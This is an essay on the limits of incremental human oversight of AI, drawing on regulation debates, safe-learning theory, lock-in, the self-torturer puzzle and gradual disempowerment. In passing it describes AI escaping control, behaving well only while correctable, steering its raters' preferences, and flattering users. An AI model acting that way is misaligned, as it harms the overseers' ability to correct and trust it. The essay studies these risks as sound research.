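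In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI instead of choosing the rules now. They propose reporting requirements for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of new models, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They argue that institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits until the risks are obvious will probably be too late. They expect the main cost to fall on taxpayers, with very little effect on innovation.

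This proposal would help to pay for the monitoring and expertise that adaptive programmes have usually lacked, but it does not specify what would trigger regulation. Governments would regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", and people with different interests may never agree that the need is clear. If Johnson and Pine are right about officials' incentives, even a well-informed regulator could put off a decision for years.

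### Two revisions in 2026

Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy help show whether revisions follow evidence or pressure. The policy, adopted in 2023, included a commitment to pause training if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Anthropic also argued that it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It promised regular public reports on risk and a published set of safety goals.

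Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told *TIME* that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. In November 2026, The Next Web reported on a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers gave the dropped commitment as one of their reasons.

Anthropic's policy relied partly on a prediction that other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, and this had mostly not come true. That was relevant to revising the policy, and the difficulty of testing models was also a good reason to change the thresholds. But neither finding suggested that the models were less dangerous, which would normally be the justification for weaker precautions. A company has the strongest reasons to reconsider a promise to pause when it is close to having to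 keep it. An earlier version of the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Outsiders can check a condition like that more easily than a general judgement about competition.

The EU's change concerned the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, including the human oversight required by Article 14. These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready and some countries had not yet appointed regulators. The heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause that July. Over 100 civil society groups opposed the wider package of changes, which they regarded as a serious loss of digital rights.

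Real evidence about preparation supported the delay, but nobody could have observed whether the duties worked, because they had never applied. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties would start a set time after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The adopted amendment kept those dates but dropped the trigger tied to the standards. This gives companies certainty, but the duties will not start earlier if the standards are finished sooner.

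The same amendment also made the law stricter. It banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, and the European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply. The victims of these apps were easy to identify and the harm was immediate, whereas people whom a flawed high-risk system turns down for a job may never find out why. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but they fit the record of adaptive management, in which institutions revise fastest when the harm is visible or a powerful group wants the change. Slow harm to scattered people usually meets neither condition.

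### Will society change slowly enough?

All of these methods depend on people having time to observe, decide and respond. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there will usually be enough time. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting people to use them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals and other institutions where mistakes are dangerous tend to adopt new technology even more cautiously.

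In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think changes in people and organisations will determine the pace. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and call for institutional reform and more investment in society's ability to withstand shocks.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), think the pace could be much faster. If AI systems can do most research, they could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries and crises of the last hundred years happening in ten, while people make decisions at the usual speed. They expect AI to help with many of the resulting problems, but warn that people will have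 to make some important decisions before that help is available.

The dispute matters because it affects whether institutions can keep up with technological change. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, slow organisations limit the speed of both change and response, so a board that takes 15 months to respond will mostly face changes that take years. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, technology will speed up while the board still takes 15 months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first high-risk duties will apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. At ten times the usual pace, over 65 years' worth of technological change would happen in that time, but lung disease would still take ten years to appear.

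History supports Kapoor and Narayanan on new technology that requires people to reorganise their work, but it supports them less once people have adopted a product, because its developer can then change it for everyone at once. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering version of GPT-4o to all its users in two days. A hospital may take years to let an AI plan its budget, but after that a software update could change every proposal overnight. The hospital's board could prepare by requiring the supplier to announce updates in advance and by testing each new version on old budgets before using it.

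## Errors that cannot be undone

A board that tests a new version of its AI on old budgets can reject that version and try another, but some mistakes allow no second attempt. Computer scientists have proved that trial and error can fail completely when a single error is permanent, and economists have shown how a society can get stuck even when nobody makes an obvious mistake.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

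Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a learner that must choose between two actions. One leads to Heaven, where every later reward is high, and the other leads to Hell, where every later reward is low. The learner cannot leave either place and has no information about which action leads where.

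Let the reward be 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and suppose the learner takes the first action with probability p. If that action leads to Hell, the learner's expected loss over T steps is p(T − 1), compared with a learner that knew which action leads to Heaven. If the second action leads to Hell, the expected loss is (1 − p)(T − 1). At least one of these losses is (T − 1)/2 or more, whatever p is. In the worse case, the average loss per step therefore stays at least about a half however long the learner continues, because it gains experience only after making the one choice that affects its reward.

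Ordinary learning guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any error. The regret guarantees for delayed feedback, for example, assume that the learner's actions don't affect the problems it meets later. Other researchers assume that the learner returns to the start after each attempt, or that it can get from any situation to any other. Some guarantees compare the learner only with the best it could still do after its own mistakes. By that standard, a learner in Hell performs perfectly, because every action there is equally bad.

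Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that most methods with proven performance assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes in training are acceptable. These assumptions are reasonable for a program learning a game, but not for a health service. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that if destruction is repeatedly possible, a learner that explores enough to become optimal in the long run will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

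### Small risks over many steps

A permanent error can also come from a long series of steps that each look safe. If every step has a 0.001 chance of a permanent error, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A board that approves twelve packages a year would take 83 years to reach 1,000 steps, but an AI that makes 300 changes a month would get there in under four months. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, the risk on each step would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

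A steadily falling error rate may not be enough to prevent a fatal error. Suppose the chance of a fatal error at step t is 1/t, starting from the second step. Over 1,000 steps, the average chance is only about 0.65% and still falling, which is a success by the standards of ordinary learning theory. But the chance of surviving all 1,000 steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × 999/1,000, which is exactly 1 in 1,000.

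### A learner that can ask for help

Since the learner can't safely find out by trying, it needs information from somewhere else. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let it consult a mentor. At each step the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. The payoff from an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe here means any irreparable harm. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs:

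μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The learner never sees these payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The learner's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The aim is for both this regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps grows.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the learner applies the mentor's advice for one situation to another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step falls by at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations, which measures how different they are.

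For any learner that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps, there are problems on which its regret approaches 1. On these problems, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the range of possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner identify it in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. With L = 1, a wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But the learner takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

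This is a worst case, and real situations usually have more in common than these sections do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell get a much better result when the mentor's policy is learnable in the ordinary sense and the learner knows what kind of policy it is. The set of possible policies must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are sufficiently spread out. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns the set can fit. The learner gives more weight to candidate policies that have matched the mentor's answers, and usually follows one of them. It asks for help when the situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the same action. The weighting limits the number of mistakes, and asking for help limits how dangerous each one can be. Both regret and the rate of asking then approach zero.

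The 2025 paper extends this to a learner that must also do useful work in a world where its actions have permanent effects. The learner and the mentor start from the same place but then act separately, so a learner in Hell is still compared with a mentor that may be in Heaven. Plaut and colleagues prove that the learner's total shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on its regret from catastrophes. That bound shrinks as T grows, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. The Heaven or Hell problem is no longer hopeless, because the learner can ask the mentor before it chooses.

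The learner must ask a large number of questions. Ignoring constants, the number grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions in the description of a situation. Over a million steps, the learner would ask on about 3% of steps with one dimension and 53% with ten. A health budget surely has more than ten dimensions. The learner must also measure similarity perfectly and observe everything relevant about its situation, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

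### What the mentor must already know

These theorems rely on the mentor for foresight. A learner has no regret if it is exactly as safe as its mentor, so if the mentor's choices carry a 63% chance of catastrophe, a learner with no regret will have the same 63% chance. As with approval training, an AI whose mentor would approve the March cut to the clinics will learn to propose such cuts. For any high-stakes use of AI, Plaut, Zhu and Russell want a mentor who is almost always safe, and they suggest that where no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI at all.

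Kosoy's model, however, requires less foresight from the mentor. It assumes a limited number of situations and of theories about how the world works. Within those limits, it is enough that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The learner can then eventually do as well as possible, even if the mentor does not. For example, the board might know that keeping a basic stop-smoking service in every district is safe without knowing the best budget. Knowledge of what is safe often comes from other institutions' disasters, so it is least available when the AI proposes something nobody has tried.

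The learner also has to recognise when its mentor's advice no longer applies. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably indicate similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, judging similarity by size alone would be misleading. Closing clinics may carry a similar jump in risk. Closing one clinic out of ten may save as much money as closing the last one, but after the last closure nobody in the region can train new advisers. An AI that judged similarity by savings would treat the last closure as familiar and wouldn't ask for advice.

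An AI could instead decide when to ask by predicting how well it would do alone. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) calculates how accurate this prediction must be. Suppose scores run from −L for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and the AI hands over to a mentor when its best expected score falls to a set threshold. (L now stands for the size of the worst loss.) An approximate predictor is sure to make the same choice as the ideal one if the ideal expected score is further from the threshold than:

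(L + 1)b + ζ

Here b is an upper bound on the predictor's error and ζ is the planning error. If b is 0.01 and the planning is exact, this margin is 0.1 when the worst loss is 9 and 1 when the worst loss is 99. The AI's forecasts must therefore be more accurate when the possible disaster is worse, before anyone can rely on it to ask for help.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) removes the mentor and lets the learner abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. This could suit a machine that can safely stop, but it suits a health service less well because delay there can also do permanent harm.

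### How harmless choices can lead to lock-in

A society can reach an irreversible state without any single disastrous act. Lock-in is a state that is impossible or prohibitively difficult to reverse. Arthur (1983) showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* how lock-in can arise when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. He published a better-known version of the model in 1989.

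Suppose hospitals are choosing between two AI systems, A and B, for planning budgets. Half prefer A, half prefer B, and they buy in random order. In the version of Arthur's model that Puffert describes in *Path Dependence*, a buyer gets a benefit of 10 from the system it prefers or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier purchase of the same system. Once A is more than 20 purchases ahead, even hospitals that prefer B do better with A, so every later hospital buys A. The same is true of B. Until one system has such a lead, each purchase is equally likely to be A or B. The hospitals are certain to settle on one system, after about 440 purchases on average, but nobody can predict which.

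The winner may also be worse overall. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 0.1 with each purchase, while B is worth 4 at first but gains 0.3. Each buyer chooses A, so B never improves. The first 100 buyers get a total of 1,495 from A, but would have got 1,885 from B. An overseer who judged each purchase separately would have approved all 100, and the feedback would have looked good throughout because A kept improving.

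A simpler process of this kind starts with an urn containing one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles, and is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. The first draw moves the share from 50% to either 33% or 67%, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Unlike Arthur's model, the urn usually settles on a mixture, but the early draws still largely determine what that mixture is. An overseer who waits for clear evidence may not get it until single decisions no longer make much difference.

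Railway track width is a real example. George Stephenson, the British engineer, built early railways with the track width he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes still use that width, although engineers have usually favoured a wider one. A railway that changed its track width on its own would no longer connect with its neighbours.

The economist Paul David made a similar argument about the QWERTY keyboard. He thought it won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence that its rival, the Dvorak layout, was much better was poor, and cited studies that found an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. They also objected to Arthur's theory, arguing that if people can foresee that B will become better, its supplier can sell it cheaply to early buyers and recover the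 money later.

Puffert answers that foresight is usually imperfect, particularly with new products, so lock-in can happen before anyone knows which option is better. Liebowitz and Margolis may well be right that markets avoid many bad outcomes, but their remedy depends on someone foreseeing the better outcome, and step-by-step oversight was supposed to make such foresight unnecessary.

### When late control has worked

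Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its harms, which suggests that late control should often fail. In the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson finds that late control has worked better than the dilemma suggests. Parson sorts cases by type but does not count them, so he gives no overall success rate.

Late control has worked best against pollution whose effects scientists already understood. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they made manufacturers clean them up. Parson also counts nuclear power and civil aviation as successes, for a different reason. Nobody could calculate every way a reactor might fail, but the danger was obvious enough for engineers to build in several layers of protection. They had to foresee how bad an accident could be, but not exactly how it would happen.

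Control has been slower and more contentious when a harm arose in a way that was new to science, such as chlorofluorocarbons' damage to the ozone layer. Parson also finds control harder when the risk depends on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology is hard to define. Parson lists AI among the hard-to-define technologies, and the effects of the health board's AI also depend heavily on how people respond to it.

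Parson warns that catching up late works only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. The good record therefore comes from problems that people could still correct after discovering them late. For harder cases, Parson recommends taking more speculative warnings seriously and imposing controls before the evidence is complete, then loosening or tightening them as people learn more.

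### Values that AI could preserve

Human institutions rarely keep the same aims for centuries, partly because their members die and their successors disagree with them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove this source of change. A digital system can store a detailed description of its values, keep many copies and repair any errors that arise. An institution run by such systems could pursue the same values for millions of years, unless something outside it was strong enough to stop it. They argued that this would be technically feasible, not that it was likely.

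Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* says that several new ways of making arrangements last could arrive in quick succession. Its author puts the chance of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own development, starting within ten years at over one in three. One example of a lasting arrangement is the division of other star systems among their first owners, which would strongly influence who ends up with them even if the owners could later trade.

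These arguments go far beyond any institution people have observed, and several long-lasting institutions with conflicting values might change or destroy one another. But a health service could experience a modest version of this much sooner. If its AI briefed new board members and helped train the next AI, the board's present priorities might outlast everyone who chose them. Later boards could still vote, but they would have learned what a good health service looks like from the AI they were supposed to judge.

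### When users and AI models learn from each other

Values may become fixed even if nobody tries to preserve them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a loop in which an AI learns from its users' beliefs and the users then learn from the AI. The users treat its answers as independent evidence, although they partly repeat what the users told it, so the users count their own opinions twice.

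In their model, N − 1 users and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Users keep making their own measurements, which are correct on average. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group is certain to reach the truth if:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

Above this limit, it is certain not to. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 cross the limit. The users' own evidence grows steadily, but their double-counted confidence grows exponentially and eventually outweighs it. Real people may trust a very large group less, which would make the limit harder to reach. Fact-checking and information from outside the loop could also pull beliefs back towards the truth.

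Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and gave them opinions on four controversial topics from Reddit. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority that had learned its views from theirs. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. These simulated people may be easier to sway than real ones, and the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority.

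The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. The researchers measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at all three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

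Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, because something else might have changed at the same time as the models. A narrower range of topics also doesn't prove that anyone's beliefs have become false or fixed. The theory is still a serious problem for an overseer who relies on approval. If patients and board members gradually adopt the AI's view that short waiting lists matter most, their approval will rise, and more feedback from the same people won't reveal the change. The board would need opinions from people who had not used the AI, and it would have to collect them before nearly everyone had used it.

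### The dispute over a "first critical try"

The problem is most extreme when an AI is powerful enough to prevent people from correcting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that people must make AI safe on the "first critical try". Developers can switch off a weak AI that misbehaves and learn from the failure, but if they discover the same fault in an AI that can defeat them, they get no chance to apply what they learned. All their evidence therefore has to come from systems too weak to defeat them, and a method that works on those systems may fail on more powerful ones.

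Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem with a century of work and unlimited attempts. But he argues that they will have to rely on early, fragile methods, because simple and robust ones usually emerge only after decades of failures.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the task to designing a space probe. Engineers can't fully reproduce the mission's conditions on Earth, but they sometimes succeed the first time because they have robust tools and strong predictive theories. The piece argues that AI research has nothing comparable.

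Critics reply that AI improves gradually and that developers release many systems before any of them could overpower humanity. Each release tests the methods that developers will use on the next. OpenAI learned from the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Anthropic learned from Claude's false tip to the police. Some critics add that if the "first try" means the last system before people lose control, it is the last of many tries, and developers will know far more by then than they do today.

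This is a good answer to anyone who expects a sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on one. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of their book, points out that the book's main scenario uses AIs that cannot improve themselves much until after people have lost control. Slow progress gives developers more warnings and more time, but they still need a method that works once the AI is strong enough to resist them.

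The dispute is therefore less about speed than about whether lessons from one system apply to a slightly stronger one. Plaut and colleagues make a comparable assumption about similar situations. If an AI's behaviour changes as gradually as its abilities do, many tests on weaker systems are good evidence about the next one. But an AI might behave well while people can correct it and differently once they cannot. A small increase in ability could then make a large difference to its behaviour, as if a spot on an X-ray became dangerous at exactly 3 mm.

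Having many tries also helps only while failure is survivable. If developers released 20 systems and each independently had a 2% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 33%. An overseer learning by trial and error therefore has to judge before each release whether anyone could still respond after a failure.

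## Acceptable steps that add up to an unacceptable result

A series of steps can lead to a result the overseer would have refused at the start, even though each step passes an honest, competent check. Checking single steps more carefully may not prevent this.

### Quinn's self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described an extreme case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Philosophy, et cetera's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) explains that the device has settings from 0 to 1,000, and that he cannot feel any difference between neighbouring ones. The highest settings are excruciating. Once a week he can try out the settings, and then he either stays put or moves up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he can never move back down.

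Setting 1 feels the same as setting 0 and comes with $10,000, so he prefers it. He prefers 2 to 1 for the same reason, and so on up to 1,000, where he has $10 million and is in agony. He would then gladly give back all the money to return to 0. His preferences are circular, although each one seems reasonable. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) points out that someone can prefer setting 51 to 4, and 103 to 51, without preferring 103 to 4.

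The man can try the worst settings every week, so he knows exactly where the dial leads. Likewise, an overseer with a perfect forecast can still end up with an unacceptable result if they only ever compare the next step with the present situation.

Quinn thought most people were in a similar position. One more bite of food won't make anyone look fatter, but many bites will, and he suggested that single puffs of a cigarette might relate to lung cancer in the same way.

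His solution was to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. The man might decide to stop at 15, with $150,000. But when he gets there, 16 will look better than 15. Chrisoula Andreou explains in *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that, according to the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how people should pursue what they want, people should not give up something they would prefer to have, all things considered. By that theory, it would be a mistake to stop at 15 or any other setting below 1,000.

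Quinn's solution therefore requires an earlier plan to override a present preference. One approach White (2015) considers in *The Problem of Self-Torture* is to ask when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. A natural answer is that people should revise a plan when they learn something new. At setting 15 the man has learned nothing new, because he already knew when he made the plan that 16 would look better than 15.

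Another solution is to deny that every step is an improvement. The man would pay more than $10 million to escape setting 1,000. If the harm from each of the 1,000 steps has a dollar value and those values add up, the average step does more than $10,000 worth of harm, so at least one step must be a bad bargain. He might find evidence of this by comparing settings more than one step apart. If 520 feels the same as 500 but 521 feels slightly worse than 500, then 520 and 521 differ in a way he cannot feel directly.

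The choice between these solutions depends partly on whether a pain can get worse without anyone being able to feel the change. For a health board, the second solution is usually more plausible, because an extra case of lung disease is real even if it doesn't show up in the statistics. But the board may still need a plan fixed in advance, since it cannot measure every small harm.

### The tyranny of small decisions

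The man with the device makes all the decisions himself, but the economist Alfred Kahn studied cases in which many people each make a small one. In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), he described the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which ran in all weather but was slow and uncomfortable, so people took a car, bus or plane when they could. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that the line lost too much revenue to continue, and that its closure in May 1959 dismayed the people who had been avoiding it.

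Each traveller had chosen how to make one trip, assuming the train would still be there for the next. Nobody had asked them whether they wanted a railway. Kahn suggested asking what each person would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If that was more than they had been spending, the closure was a market failure.

The health board's AI could repeat this mistake. Suppose most smokers get help from a pharmacy and go to a clinic only after a bad relapse. Clinic attendance is low, so the AI proposes shorter hours, and attendance falls further. Attendance figures measure how often people use the clinics but not how much they value having them available.

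In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to nature. He noted that almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, without anyone planning the overall loss. In the Florida Everglades, people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells one by one, and together these reduced the flow of water into the national park and made droughts and fires worse.

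Odum's essay is two pages long and doesn't test its explanation against others. Some of the people who drained marshes may have known how much was being lost overall and not cared. Odum also assumes that the public would have voted to keep the marshes, though that seems likely. His examples are more useful for showing how easily a large decision can be made without a vote.

### Three ways the harm can build up

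Some effects are too small to notice one at a time. Suppose 1,800 people a year quit smoking in the region, and each monthly package cuts back the clinics enough to lower that number by four. Two yearly totals typically differ by about 60 by chance, so the board might investigate only if the total falls by more than twice that, or 120.

| Year of cuts | Expected fall since the previous year | Expected fall since the year before the cuts |
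|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26 |
| 2 | 48 | 74 |
| 3 | 48 | 122 |
| 5 | 48 | 218 |
| 10 | 48 | 458 |

A board that compares each year with the last has about a one in ten chance of investigating in a typical year. It has about a one in three chance of never investigating in ten years, by which time the number of people quitting in the region has fallen by a quarter. If the board compared each year with the original figure, it would probably notice the decline by the fourth year. The board's mistake is to treat a harm too small to measure as zero. If harms and benefits simply add up and the board counts each at its true size, a series of worthwhile exchanges must be worthwhile in total.

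That reasoning fails when the total crosses a threshold. Suppose the region has 20 stop-smoking advisers, and its training course needs at least 10 of them to supervise trainees. Each package removes one adviser and saves the same amount of money. The course stays open through the first 10 packages, so the only loss from each cut seems to be a few appointments.

But the cuts also use up the safety margin. Suppose each adviser has a 10% chance of leaving during a year and the board can't hire replacements until the next. The chance of losing the course that year is about 0.2% with 15 advisers, 11% with 12, 30% with 11 and 65% with 10. Someone who checks only whether the course can run today will approve the tenth cut as readily as the first. Similarly, the Ithaca railway lost passengers gradually, but its service stopped all at once.

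The board's standard of judgement can also shift along with the situation. A rule that clinic spending must never fall more than 5% below last year's lets the board cut spending by about 40% in ten years (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Members also retire, and their replacements treat the service they find as normal. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome", writing that each generation of his colleagues judged fish stocks by their size at the start of its own career.

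A shift in values is harder to deal with than a forgotten baseline. A board that has overlooked a hundred small losses will probably be alarmed when it sees the total, but it may be satisfied if it has come to regard short waiting lists as the purpose of the service.

### When the AI changes the preferences it is judged by

Micah Carroll and colleagues formalize this last problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Standard models of AI decision-making use one fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores the move from situation s to situation s′ by action a. Carroll and colleagues use a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently wants. The AI's actions can change θ, and the same move can score differently under different values of θ.

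Suppose the AI can keep the clinics or gradually run them down. If it keeps them, the board continues to care about prevention and scores the result 6. If it runs them down, five years of good news about surgery changes the board's priorities. The later board scores that result 8, but the original board would have scored it 3. An AI trained on the later board's score learns to run down the clinics, which earns a higher score partly because the board's priorities have changed.

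Carroll and colleagues show that existing training methods can reward this kind of influence. Myopic training removes the reward for changing the board's values now to win approval later, though an AI that deliberately steers its raters is a separate problem. The board's values can still drift as a side effect, which will change what it approves.

Holding the AI to the original board's values forever would prevent the drift, but it would also prevent the board from learning. For example, its members might originally have cared too little about people waiting in pain. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change, and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious. This is good evidence that an overseer can't use a simple formula to decide which changes of mind to trust.

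### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary improvements in AI could cause humanity to lose control over society through small, acceptable steps, without a sudden takeover. In their account, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and people read and watch more of what AI produces. Governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work have less reason to listen to them. Each change makes the others harder to resist, and the result could be permanent.

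Later papers describe how the steps might add up. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes people losing control gradually through local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. Together, these decisions could erode people's ability to set goals as well as achieve them. *Who's in Charge* (2026) considers teams of people and AI whose work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone. If these teams are more efficient, they may still displace people, who then lose ways to influence what happens. Restricting AI to an advisory role may not help much, because its influence can grow as people come to rely on it, a process that *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models. If this happened to the health board, it would keep its veto but use it less and less.

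In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts much of the argument that people could gradually lose power to AI. Even if people earn no wages, he argues, some will still own capital, and governments can tax income from AI. He expects power to become concentrated among a few people, which he also considers dangerous, but he sees little reason why those people would lose control of AI systems that do what they want. He guesses that everyone losing power in this way is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to an aligned AI that makes them better than people do.

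Defenders of the argument reply that formal ownership may not bring real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. They also argue that consumers can't steer culture through their choices if culture forms their preferences. Some critics answer that kings lost their power through open conflict, including rebellions and the beheading of at least two kings.

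Much of the dispute concerns competition. If one company keeps people in charge and its rival doesn't, the careful company may fall behind. How far depends on whether it loses ground once or repeatedly. A single loss of 2% of its output would leave it 2% behind, but falling another 2% behind every year would leave it about a third smaller than its rival after 20 years. Defenders expect repeated losses, because people are slow and checking AI is expensive. Critics think that once developers know how to align AI, a company's AI could compete just as hard while still deferring to its owners.

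Davidson also asks why people couldn't respond to these problems as they emerge. Because the process is slow, they would understand it better later and could use more capable AI. This argument applies the case for step-by-step oversight to a whole society, and it is a good reason not to settle every detail now. But it depends on people noticing the loss, still being able to reverse it and still regarding it as a loss. Davidson describes a world where these conditions fail. Companies sell AI that flatters its users, people prefer systems that play down the danger, and they adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing.

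Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse, when people also organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on AI. Jedlička expects different countries to follow different paths, some of which might reverse. This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to contain a revolt. The textile workers and screenwriters also knew what they were losing. People are much less likely to organise over a loss they don't know about, as with smokers who would have quit at a clinic that has since closed.

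### Agents with no clear point for intervention

The same problem arises on a smaller scale in everyday use of AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, and it handles dozens of items an hour. There is little point in having the agent if the leader checks every item, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may not recognise a harmful one until after the damage has happened.

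Suppose the agent declines its user's meetings with her students whenever a deadline is near. Each refusal is sensible, but there is always another deadline, and after six months she has met almost none of them. Baum and colleagues distinguish the immediate reasons for an action from the broader plans and values behind it. A self-driving car can brake and merge correctly every time and still fail to follow its passenger's preference for safety over speed.

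They propose that people set an agenda before the agent starts, with rules, values and conditions under which it must stop and ask. Afterwards, people inspect what it did and revise the agenda. The research leader might require the agent to ask her once it has declined three students in a month. The health board's agenda might let the AI make 300 small changes a month but require a vote when the changes together remove an adviser.

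This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the leader has to suspect in advance that she might neglect students. The inspection can reveal a pattern she missed, if she looks at enough refusals together.

### What the remedies require people to foresee

The simplest remedy is a cumulative limit. The board could require a special vote before total cuts to the clinics exceed 10% of their original budget. If each package cuts half a percent of that budget, the board can pass 20 packages before it has to stop and consider the total. This limit resembles Quinn's stopping point, and it works even if every package looks good when the board reaches it.

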